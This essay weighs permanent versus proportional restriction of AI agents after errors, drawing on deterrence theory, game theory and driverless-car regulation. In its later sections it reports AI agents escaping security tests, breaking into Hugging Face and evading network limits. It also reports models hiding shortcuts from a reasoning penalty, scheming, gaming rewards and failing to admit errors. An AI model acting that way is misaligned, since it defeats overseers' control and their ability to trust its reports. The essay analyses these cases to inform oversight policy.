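The best-known warning about harsh penalties for small offences comes from the economist George Stigler's essay *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970). Stigler wrote that, to a first approximation, offenders respond to the expected punishment, so a one in ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters them about as much as a certain fine of $100. Raising the punishment therefore seems to deter more crime at little expense, but offenders also choose how serious an offence to commit. If the state executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, someone who has decided on an assault has nothing more to lose by killing the victim. A thief who would lose his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Economists call the extra discouragement from committing a more serious offence marginal deterrence.

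Policy A removes marginal deterrence after the first error. Suppose an IT manager cancels a mistaken delete command just in time, and the board applies Policy A to near misses as well as actual losses. Having technicians approve every task from then on would cost the hospital $7.3 million in today's money. If the manager reports the near miss, this cost is certain. If she hides it and there is a 20% chance that the board finds out, the expected cost is only $1.46 million, because Policy A has no heavier restriction left for an error that somebody concealed. (The board could dismiss her, but it would need a separate rule for that.)

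Policy B allows a heavier response to concealment. Suppose a reported near miss requires technicians to approve deletions for a month, at a cost of about $1,500, while a concealed one leads to permanent revocation if the board discovers it. Hiding the error then has a lower expected cost than reporting it only if the chance of discovery is below about one in 4,800.

Defenders of Policy A can reply that its main effect comes before any error, when people decide how careful to be. If the hospital has a 1% chance each year of an error that triggers the rule, the threat of losing $7.3 million justifies spending up to $73,000 a year to prevent one. The threat of a month of approvals justifies only $15. But losing the records would also cost the hospital $100 million, which already justifies spending $1 million a year, so Policy A adds about 7% to the hospital's existing incentive. It would add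 much more for somebody who could prevent the error but wouldn't bear the loss, such as a developer whose contract limits its liability.

A penalty also deters less if it often falls on people who did nothing wrong. Stigler points out that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the gap between the punishment that offenders and everyone else can expect. If a developer can lose its contract as easily over a technician's wrong label as over a fault in the model, it gains less by fixing the model.

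Stigler thought heavy penalties were unnecessary for first offenders, who may have offended almost by accident. He compared setting a penalty to estimating a person's lasting tendency to offend from a sample of their behaviour, an estimate that becomes more accurate with longer observation. This is a reason to count the agent's error-free tasks as well as its error.

### Whether a model can be deterred

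A threat deters a thief because he knows about it, expects to suffer if it is carried out, and wants to avoid that. It isn't clear that any of these conditions applies to an AI model. A suspension doesn't change the model, and a running copy may have no information about the rule.

The hospital could state in the agent's instructions that it will permanently lose its autonomy if it deletes patient records. This might well change what the agent does, but a plain order not to delete patient records might work just as well, as a clear prohibition did when it stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's reruns. The threat would add something only if the model was disposed to protect its own autonomy. Operators shouldn't want a model like that, because it would also have a reason to hide its errors and resist being restricted.

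Training can change a model's behaviour without the threat of restriction. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports an experiment with the evaluation group Apollo Research. OpenAI trained two models to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested.

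Bad training can make a model sensitive to something very specific. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could cheat on. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to succeed at its task. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the same model refused ordinary requests to help with terrorism or escape to the internet, but could be induced to comply when the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible. Its training had rewarded high scores, and the prospect of a score affected what it did. An ordinary model has no similar training that would make it sensitive to losing its permission to delete files.

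For now, deterrence has to work mainly on the developer, who can retrain the model and test it better, but it works only if the developer loses something. Banning one copy at one hospital costs the developer almost nothing. If 1,000 hospitals each pay $50,000 a year for the same version and all of them drop it for six months, the developer loses $25 million. The prospect of that loss gives the developer equally strong reasons to test the model thoroughly and to insist that the label was to blame.

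### Trust when accidents happen

The hospital and the developer are in what game theorists call a repeated game, because they deal with each other repeatedly and each can respond to what the other did before. In each round, the developer decides whether to test its releases carefully, and the hospital decides whether to grant the agent autonomy. Both do well if the developer is careful and the hospital grants autonomy. But the hospital can see only the agent's errors, not how careful the developer was, and even a careful developer's agent sometimes makes errors.

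Suppose each round has a 2% chance of an apparent breach when the developer has been careful. If the hospital permanently withdraws autonomy after any breach, cooperation lasts 50 rounds on average (1/0.02), with an even chance of ending within 35. If the hospital instead suspends autonomy for five rounds and then restores it, an average cycle has 50 rounds of cooperation and five of suspension, so the two sides cooperate about 91% of the time for as long as the relationship lasts.

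A short suspension must still make carelessness unprofitable. Five rounds of suspension cost the developer about 4.5 rounds' worth of benefit, because it would have had autonomy for only 91% of those rounds anyway. If cutting corners raises the chance of a breach from 2% to 30%, the expected cost of doing so once is 28% of 4.5, or about 1.3 rounds' benefit. The developer will be careful as long as cutting corners saves less than that. The table gives the same limit for longer suspensions, and for carelessness that raises the chance of a breach to only 5%. (It ignores discounting.)

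| Suspension after a breach | Share of rounds with cooperation | Largest saving deterred, if carelessness raises the risk to 30% | Largest saving deterred, if it raises the risk to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 91% | 1.3 rounds' benefit | 0.14 |
| 20 rounds | 71% | 4.0 | 0.43 |
| 50 rounds | 50% | 7.0 | 0.75 |
| Permanent | 0% in the long run | 14 | 1.5 |

Permanent withdrawal deters the most, but the hospital loses nearly all the cooperation. A five-round suspension is usually enough when carelessness quickly shows up as errors. When it rarely does, even a 50-round suspension deters little, and the hospital would do better to inspect the developer's testing. If carelessness were easier to detect, so that it raised the chance of an apparent breach to 30% instead of 5%, any of these threats would be about nine times as strong.

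In the model, a breach does no damage beyond the lost cooperation. Over 1,000 rounds, the five-round suspension allows about 18 breaches, while permanent withdrawal allows one. If each breach destroyed patient records, cooperating 91% of the time would not make up for the damage. The argument for temporary punishment therefore applies only to errors the hospital can recover from, or to restoring powers that can no longer cause a disaster.

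### Punishing the blameless

Economists worked out the logic of temporary punishment by studying cartels, groups of companies that agree to restrict output and keep prices high. In an earlier model by James Friedman, the companies respond to cheating by competing with each other forever. They can infer cheating with certainty, so nobody cheats, and the threat costs them nothing because they never have to carry it out.

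Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. A low price could mean that a member cheated or that customers bought less. The members agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period, then return to the cartel.

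In this model no company ever cheats, and all of them can work that out. They still carry out the punishment each time the price falls, because without it each would gain by overproducing. Green and Porter also mention that the length of the punishment could depend on how far the price had fallen, which is close to proportional restriction.

Under Policy B, the hospital restores the agent's powers when investigators find that somebody else was at fault. The hospital can usually excuse the blameless because it can investigate, whereas the companies in Green and Porter's model have no way of finding out what happened. If the model applied to the hospital, the hospital would have to complete the suspension even after clearing the developer, or the developer would stop taking care. The worse the hospital's investigations are, the stronger the case for a minimum suspension that applies whatever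 the investigators find.

### An experiment with forced mistakes

People who play repeated games for money tend to be patient. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 volunteers at a Harvard laboratory play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a series of anonymous partners. In each round, a player could pay a small cost to give the partner a benefit 1.5 to four times as large, or do neither. After each round, there was a seven in eight chance of another with the same partner.

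In most sessions, the computer also reversed one choice in eight at random. Players were told when it had reversed their own choice but not their partner's, so they couldn't tell whether a partner who gave nothing had done so deliberately. At this error rate, if both players responded to the first failure by never cooperating again, cooperation would last about four rounds on average, roughly half the length of a typical game.

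In games with forced mistakes, when the benefits were large enough to make cooperation a rational strategy, players kept cooperating in 63–77% of the rounds immediately after their partner's first failure, compared with 13–42% in similar games without forced mistakes. They also tried again somewhat more often after cooperation had broken down (18–33% compared with 6–28%). All the successful strategies involved overlooking the first failure, and many involved returning to cooperation after punishing a partner. Camerer and colleagues later repeated the study, and the entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's database of replications records the replication as successful.

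Patience was not always the most profitable strategy in the experiment. Players who never cooperated earned the most when the benefit of cooperating was only 1.5 times the cost. Some common cooperative strategies also ended in permanent punishment, but only after two or three failures. The experiment is therefore better evidence against reacting harshly to a single error than against permanent punishment itself.

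Fudenberg and colleagues separate leniency, which means not punishing the first failure, from forgiveness, which means cooperating again after a punishment. Leniency is sensible when a partner's failure costs a player at most 27 cents, as in the laboratory, but not when the hospital loses patient records. Policy B isn't lenient, because it restricts the agent at once, but it can be forgiving.

### Protecting people who report errors

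Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports, including reports of their own mistakes, to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and it has no power to punish anybody. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish pilots, but it generally won't fine them or suspend their licences for a violation if they report it to NASA within ten days, it was not deliberate, and they have no other violation on record from the previous five years.

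This protection is for near misses, not accidents or crimes. Regulators would otherwise struggle to find out about near misses because nothing has visibly gone wrong. The hospital's cancelled deletion was a near miss that perhaps only one technician knows about.

The hospital could protect that technician and still restrict the agent, because the immunity applies to the person who reports. Under a one-strike rule, immunity may not be enough to encourage reporting. The technician's department would still lose the agent permanently, and colleagues who had to take on its 200 tasks a day might resent the technician. People do hold back damaging facts when a lot depends on them, as the robotaxi company Cruise did after a crash in 2023. A better arrangement is to keep the restriction short and narrow after a prompt report, and to reserve the severe restriction for errors that somebody hid.

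### Whether agents admit their own errors

The hospital would need fewer reports from staff if the agent reliably admitted its own mistakes, but most of the models that researchers have tested don't. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a benchmark published in November, contains 129 errors that AI agents made during simulated work, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. The researchers restored each situation just after the error and had 12 models continue from there, in a total of 5,760 runs. In some runs they gave the model no help, and in others they told it that an error had occurred, showed it where, or gave it guidance on repairing the damage.

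Recovery was rare. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of runs without help and 27% with a repair plan. In tasks with a simulated customer, a full recovery included telling the customer about the error. Some errors could not be fixed. But even when the researchers had already shown that a fix worked, the best model with a plan recovered in only 54% of the customer service and scripted tasks.

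The differences in honesty were larger. In the simulated telecoms and banking tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs without a repair plan. No other model did so in more than 6% of these runs, even when the researchers had pointed out the error. With a plan, six models told the customer in over 60% of their runs, though some rarely repaired anything. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, told the customer in 61% of its runs with a plan but corrected the error in none of them.

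Nobody had threatened these models with losing their autonomy, so fear of punishment can't explain why they didn't report their errors, and a milder restriction policy wouldn't change that. The repair plans, which covered when to involve the user, did far more to get the models to report errors. An operator who wants an agent to report its errors should therefore first tell it to, then test whether it does.

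Most of the benchmark's runs began from another model's error, so they don't directly show how often a model admits its own. The benchmark tested only ten models with downloadable weights and two from OpenAI, and nobody checked the automated judgements about admissions against human ones. Still, operators can't assume that an agent will admit an error, and a finished task is weak evidence that the error was fixed. In one group of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the final check had left the original error in place, including a duplicate payment.

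Admitting an error also can't always limit the damage. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 runs step by step to find when repair became impossible. They could pinpoint the moment in nine runs, and each time it was the mistaken action itself. In 14 others, the error was still fixable at the end of the run. An agent that admits its error would be valuable in those 14 runs, but only preventing the error would have helped in the nine.

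### Penalising the admission instead of the act

A badly designed penalty can teach a model to stop mentioning what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (earning a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which a penalty had access to the model's reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in its solutions track the true number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned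 shortcuts by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty lacked that access, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The first run was small and wasn't part of any released model's training.

The training run repeatedly adjusted the model's weights in response to the penalty. Revoking a permission leaves the weights unchanged, so a hospital could restrict the same model version many times without teaching it to hide its errors.

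If a developer loses customers each time its agent admits an error, it has a reason to train the model on the incidents that led to restrictions. Training that penalises sentences such as "I deleted the wrong volume" could produce an agent that admits fewer errors but makes just as many. Customers would see fewer reported errors and might conclude that the agent had improved.

thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors, so that the model's reasoning stays useful for spotting misbehaviour. Anthropic, however, found that several software faults had caused some of its training runs to use the model's reasoning by mistake. A hospital can protect itself by basing restrictions on server logs of what the agent did, and by never making a restriction harsher because the agent admitted the error.

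### Officials who restore too early

The best argument for a fixed rule is that some of the people who would otherwise review the agent may have good reasons of their own to pass it. A careful review can work better than permanent revocation, but only if the reviewers are willing to fail the agent.

Suppose the review leaves a 20% chance that the agent is defective, and that a defective agent would destroy $100 million worth of records within the next ten years. Restoring its autonomy has an expected loss of $20 million and a benefit of at most $7.3 million, so the hospital should refuse. But suppose a manager who plans to leave in two years makes the decision. If the loss is equally likely to happen at any time in the ten years, there is only a 4% chance that it happens while she is there. If being dismissed would cost her $200,000, her expected cost is $8,000, and her department avoids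 20 hours of approvals a day. This incentive could lead even an honest manager to overrate the evidence for restoring the agent.

A one-strike rule takes this decision away from her. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) helps assess whether that is worth it. In his terms, lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, before people act, while officials settle the content of a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, afterwards. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules make more sense for situations that come up often.

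By this test, a single hospital that expects one serious error a decade should use a standard, because working out a good rule for every possible error would waste effort. A regulator or developer that handles errors from thousands of hospitals has more reason to use a rule. Kaplow's analysis is more about the cost of making and applying law than about biased officials, but the pressure on the manager is another reason to decide in advance how to respond to errors.

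Kaplow also warns against assuming that rules have to be simple. The hospital could decide in advance that the agent regains its power to delete only after 3,000 clean reruns, a successful restoration from backup and the signature of somebody outside the IT department. That would be both a fixed rule and a version of Policy B. Commercial pressure is therefore a reason to bind the manager in advance, but not a reason to make the restriction permanent.

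Defenders of Policy A can answer that every extra condition gives the manager something to argue about, such as whether the reruns were realistic, while a permanent ban leaves only the question of whether the rule applies. But with millions of dollars at stake, the manager would contest that question, insisting that the records were recoverable or that a technician had caused the loss. Officials who think a penalty is too harsh may also decline to impose it, much as California has rarely used its sanctions against driverless-car companies.

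There is some evidence that reviewers let too much through, but not that money is the reason. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments (the simulated tasks on which its models practise) as false alarms, which left the environments in use longer than they should have been. Anthropic said it had been creating environments faster than it could check them. It didn't mention commercial pressure, although competition presumably contributed to the pace.

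Anthropic responded by limiting its reviewers' discretion and did not ban anything permanently. In April it had frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It reinstated the flagged environments only after they were fixed, and each had to pass a new review before the next training run. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. These measures are close to a proportional restriction with strict conditions, but Anthropic found that some flawed environments still got through.

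### People who give up on algorithms too soon

Officials can also be too harsh, especially if they have watched the agent fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments in which people chose whether to base their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. The model was more accurate, but participants who had seen it make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

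Later experiments support a narrower version of this finding. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm, so there is no general dislike of algorithms. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger and colleagues (2021) found no difference in how much people relied on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers. A difference appeared once people became familiar with an adviser that made errors, but disappeared when the adviser visibly improved.

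A board that has just spent a week apologising to patients is likely to react this way, and Policy A would make that reaction permanent. Stigler observed that enforcement agencies don't fully count the costs they impose on the people they regulate. Similarly, a board that never sees the technicians' workload could overlook the burden the restriction places on them.

However, the model in the experiments really was more accurate, and the stakes were small. The hospital doesn't know whether its agent is safer than its technicians, so losing confidence in it may be reasonable. The experiments are a reason to compare the agent's record with the technicians' before deciding, but not to trust the agent.

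The IT manager is therefore likely to restore the agent's powers too early, and the board is likely to restore them too late or never. The hospital could ask someone else, such as an engineer from another hospital group, to judge whether the agent has met the conditions. That person should neither gain from the agent's work nor have to answer for the deletion.

Staff may also find it easier to accept the agent again if they keep some control over it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst et al., 2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Technicians who can edit the agent's proposals will probably become more comfortable with it too. That helps if the agent is sound, but the hospital shouldn't treat their comfort as evidence that it is.

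## How regulators and AI companies have restricted autonomous systems

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which driverless cars may use the state's roads. It has taken permits away from two companies after crashes, and until April 2026 the law allowed it no milder penalty. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to make similar decisions about their own AI systems, and nobody else set the terms.

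### Pony.ai and Cruise

California's first rules for driverless cars took effect in April 2018. If a company broke them, the DMV could only suspend or revoke its permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators.

Pony.ai was the first to lose its California permit, after one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Federal investigators found that a rare combination of tiny rounding errors could make the software incorrectly register that it had lost track of the car's location. The driving system had shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code, and the federal regulator accepted the repair for all three affected cars. By late 2022, California had let the company resume testing, but only with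 a safety driver. Pony.ai has since moved its operations out of the state.

In the earlier case, investigators found a specific cause, the developer fixed it, and the system came back with less autonomy than before. With luck, the hospital's case will end the same way.

In August 2023, a state regulator let Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, offer rides around the clock. Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at junctions, and one was involved in a collision with a fire engine. The DMV, a separate state agency, could have suspended Cruise's permits but instead negotiated a voluntary agreement under which the company halved its fleet.

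On 2 October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise met officials the next day and showed them a video that ended at the first stop. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Eleven days later it took away Cruise's permission to run cars without a driver.

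The Assembly's paper states in one place that the DMV revoked Cruise's permit and in another that it suspended it. The order that the California DMV (2023) sent to Cruise settles the question. It suspends the permit until Cruise shows that it has corrected the faults. (The paper also uses "revoked" for Pony.ai, so that may have been a suspension too. It mentions a further suspension of Pony.ai, apparently over its test drivers, but the dates are hard to reconcile.)

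The order was severe but far from a one-strike rule. The DMV gave two reasons for it, the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it, so it is unclear whether the DMV would have acted as harshly on the crash alone. The crash happened under Cruise's permit for commercial service. The DMV also suspended the permit for driverless testing, because the test cars might respond to a pedestrian in the same way, but Cruise could still test with a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The suspension had no set length, and the DMV told Cruise what it would have to do to get the permits back.

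Cruise never got its suspended DMV permits back. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service before it was clear whether Cruise could meet the DMV's conditions, and in February 2025 Cruise announced that it would not return. General Motors still uses the technology in its driver assistance system, where a person stays behind the wheel. The open-ended suspension became permanent without anyone deciding that it should. A long suspension might have the same result for an agent that a hospital rents from a small developer.

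### Penalties too heavy to use

As many as 58 companies have held permits to test in California with a driver, and the DMV acted against two in eight years. One explanation is that its penalties were too severe for most of the problems it saw. The Assembly's paper supports this explanation for August 2023, when the DMV settled for a smaller fleet because its formal powers allowed only more drastic measures.

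During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and a dispatcher trying to get some of them moved spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo was providing more than a million trips a month in California, so suspending its permit over some blocked roads would have been out of proportion. The DMV took no formal action against the company.

But a rarely used penalty may still work. The companies may have been careful because they could lose everything, and Cruise presumably agreed to halve its fleet because the DMV could have stopped it completely. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

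A simple example shows what a regulator loses when it can only suspend. Suppose a fleet produces $1 million of benefit a month and $800,000 of expected harm, and that 10% of its trips, on crowded downtown streets, cause 60% of the harm. (The figures are invented, and every trip is equally valuable.)

| Response | Benefit left | Harm left | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1 million | $800,000 | $200,000 |
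| Suspend the whole fleet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Halve the fleet | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Keep the fleet off those streets | $900,000 | $320,000 | $580,000 |

A narrow limit would nearly triple the net benefit here, but a regulator that can only suspend should do nothing. Halving the fleet is worse than doing nothing, because it removes good and bad trips alike. It could still make sense while engineers look for the fault, since fewer cars means fewer accidents. But it leaves the risk of each trip unchanged, and the August 2023 agreement to halve the fleet did not prevent the crash in October.

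In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority told the state that the driverless-car failures reported by the public were concentrated on downtown streets and streets with public transport. This was some evidence that Cruise's problems clustered, though the pattern may partly reflect where the cars drove and where people were around to notice failures.

### California's new rules

The autonomous vehicle rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026 let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, operating areas and hours, speed, and the weather its cars may drive in. The DMV can also require a safety driver under certain conditions. A company can ask the DMV to lift a limit by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. The limit stays until the DMV agrees, even if the case is forgotten.

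As the law firm Covington notes, the DMV can still revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define. A company therefore can't tell in advance whether a particular failure will lead to the loss of some night-time trips or of its whole business.

Regulators also need better information to impose smaller penalties. The DMV used to hear about stranded cars only from social media and the news. Companies must now report them, including how long each car blocked the road and whether it got in the way of emergency crews. Police officers can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the California State Assembly points out that the notice carries no specified penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV will do with it. Similarly, the hospital can't respond in proportion to its agent's small errors if it hears only about the disasters.

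Companies also have to get their permits in stages. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must drive ordinary cars 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to launch commercial service. Those 100,000 miles are weak statistical evidence about the worst accidents, since Kalra and Paddock's calculation for road deaths required 2,750 times as many. So the DMV also asks for a safety case, and its decision will have to rest mostly on that.

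Some changes to a company's service, such as operating on different days or at a higher level of automation, require a modified permit with more testing and paperwork. This is a practical requirement because evidence about one version of a system may not apply to the next, but it gives companies a reason to delay changes that would make their cars safer.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI paused

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and found the incidents involving Claude. Both companies stopped some of their work and resumed it in stages. The table also includes a later pause at OpenAI.

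| What the company paused | Condition for restarting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own security tests | A monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and better isolation for high-risk tests | Running again by 31 August |
| Security tests of Anthropic's unreleased models by outside partners | Partners commit to rules on isolation, clear limits and live monitoring | Running again by 31 August |
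| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | A similar monitor and, for some, a manual review | Most training resumed after several weeks, but some environments were still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI's research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | A separate check of each type of work against new security controls | Some resumed, but many involving Astra, its most capable model, were still paused on 18 August |
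| Training, testing and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models, in September | Proof that a security gap was closed, and further attempts to break out | Resumed on 1 October |

Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm before a test that the task can be solved, because models facing an impossible task are more likely to look for a way around the limits. It also wants limits phrased as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a model may discover that a description is false.

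OpenAI restarted its safety research first. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in August, while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That is a large, continuing use of computing power, but it lets the company keep most of the benefit of running its models.

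Most of these restrictions applied to a kind of work, not to a model. Mythos 5 had behaved worst in Anthropic's incidents, yet at the end of August some partners could still use it without its usual security safeguards, and Anthropic was still writing rules for those partners. The DMV, by contrast, extended Cruise's suspension to its test cars because they might share the fault.

Some evidence supports restricting the setting a model runs in rather than banning the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this kind of test could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. If the same is true outside OpenAI's own tests, banning the model everywhere would prevent a lot of safe work. But a 100-fold reduction may not be enough for a model that does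 the same task a million times.

### Restarting too early

OpenAI had tried a quicker fix before the Hugging Face breach, and it failed. On 4 July, heavy activity by its agents knocked out an internal service. Staff closed one security hole, removed exposed passwords, rebuilt the service and restarted the security tests. They didn't yet understand that agents had been using the service to communicate and reach the internet. By 8 July the agents were doing both again, and they broke into Hugging Face within days.

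Another team at OpenAI had seen some of this behaviour in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know its significance. The hospital could easily make the same mistake if staff restored a deleted volume, corrected its label and let the agent carry on without learning that a technician on another shift remembered it trying something similar in spring.

OpenAI took more care with a different model, trained to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model showed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. It kept looking for ways past its limits where earlier models tended to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused access and turned those failures into new tests. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI also trained the model further and rebuilt part of the monitoring before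 restoring access with restrictions. Of all the companies' responses, this one most resembles Policy B, although the extra training had changed the model somewhat.

### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to answer a question using stored web pages found another way around its internet restrictions. It used a gap in the network controls to send questions to a public chatbot. The content was harmless, and one question asked for the capital of France.

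OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. This was its second halt in three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report that links the pause to news that the company's agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the pause to the gap in the network. The company had argued that the training was safe on the mistaken assumption that the model couldn't reach the internet.

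The response was slower than it should have been. In August, OpenAI had announced that staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm. In September, the run failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. It isn't clear whether this alert had top priority, but the delay shows that a restriction depends on someone being ready to impose it.

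Training resumed on 1 October. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded in several ways, including reaching the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they found. It found no easy route to the internet that agents could also hide from its monitors.

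Eleven days is far too short to show that a model has become safe, and OpenAI didn't claim that it had. Most of its evidence was about the barriers around the model. Those barriers are a reasonable basis for restarting if they work, but the evidence came from OpenAI, which wanted to restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its safeguards, but as of late October neither group had verified the repairs.

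### Has any company banned a model for good?

OpenAI came closest to a one-strike rule in September, when it announced that it would never resume training the model that had reached the chatbot, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. However, the decision ended one version's development rather than barring a model from one class of tasks while letting it do others.

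The company also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, without saying for how long. In late September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). Tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. No customer had used it yet, so the company was responding to a failed pre-release test, not punishing an error.

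None of the published responses from Anthropic and OpenAI permanently bars a model from a class of tasks. This is only weak evidence against such bans, because both companies earn money from their models and can more easily abandon a faulty version and build another. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after it began to game its rewards, then continued from a saved copy that hadn't learned to do so. A developer that permanently gives up a version may therefore lose days or months of work, while a hospital that bans all future versions loses the benefit of every improvement.

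### A study of 9,705 news articles

A few well-documented cases may not be typical. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, studied responses to AI failures on a much larger scale, using 9,705 news articles from three public databases of AI incidents. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract what each article said about the response, and found at least one response in 6,893 articles. The model then assigned each of these articles up to five of 32 categories, and the researchers checked 300 of the results by hand.

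The study started from a list of 23 categories that other researchers had built from 13 published frameworks. That list had no separate category for switching off a feature or withdrawing a system after a failure, but organisations had done these things often enough that the study added two categories. One covers limits on the system itself, such as removing a feature or taking a service offline. The other covers limits on its use, such as pausing a launch or keeping a system out of a particular country.

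It is harder to determine how often systems are restricted or withdrawn. The nine categories that the researchers added received 9,629 of the 23,994 labels (40%), but restrictions and withdrawals account for only some of these. The rest include lawsuits, fines, compensation, investigations, staff training and flat denials.

The study can't show how often organisations choose permanent restrictions, because its categories mix permanent and temporary ones. Withdrawing a model for good gets the same label as disabling a feature for a week. In one of its examples, Air Canada suspended its chatbot after the bot's mistake about refunds cost the airline US$482 plus legal expenses, and the label would be the same whether the chatbot returned a month later or never.

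News coverage probably makes permanent restrictions look more common than they are. Reporters write about a chatbot on the day a company switches it off, but few check a year later whether it is back. The study also counts articles rather than incidents, so one famous failure can be counted many times. Most of the systems in these databases are not agents in the sense that matters for the hospital.

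### How large the losses were

None of these cases involved a loss on the scale that the ruin argument assumes. The Cruise crash was terrible for the pedestrian, but the harm could not spread. The Hugging Face breach exposed a limited amount of private data, and in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still considered it the most severe event the company had seen. The agents that wandered around government websites collected only public information.

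The companies could recover from their mistakes. OpenAI restarted its tests too early in July and suffered a worse breach, but it repaired the damage and tightened its controls. If that breach had destroyed something irreplaceable, the lessons would have come too late. A record of pausing, fixing and restarting is therefore good evidence about recoverable errors, but provides very little evidence about irreversible ones.

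There are also far too few cases, since the table of pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI contains only five restarts, two of them partial. Even if all five were independent and none ever led to a catastrophe, the statistical method behind the rule of three would rule out only a risk above about 45% per restart. Nobody thinks the risk is anywhere near that high, but that judgment has to rest on knowledge of the systems rather than on the record of restarts.

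### Lifetime bans for truck drivers

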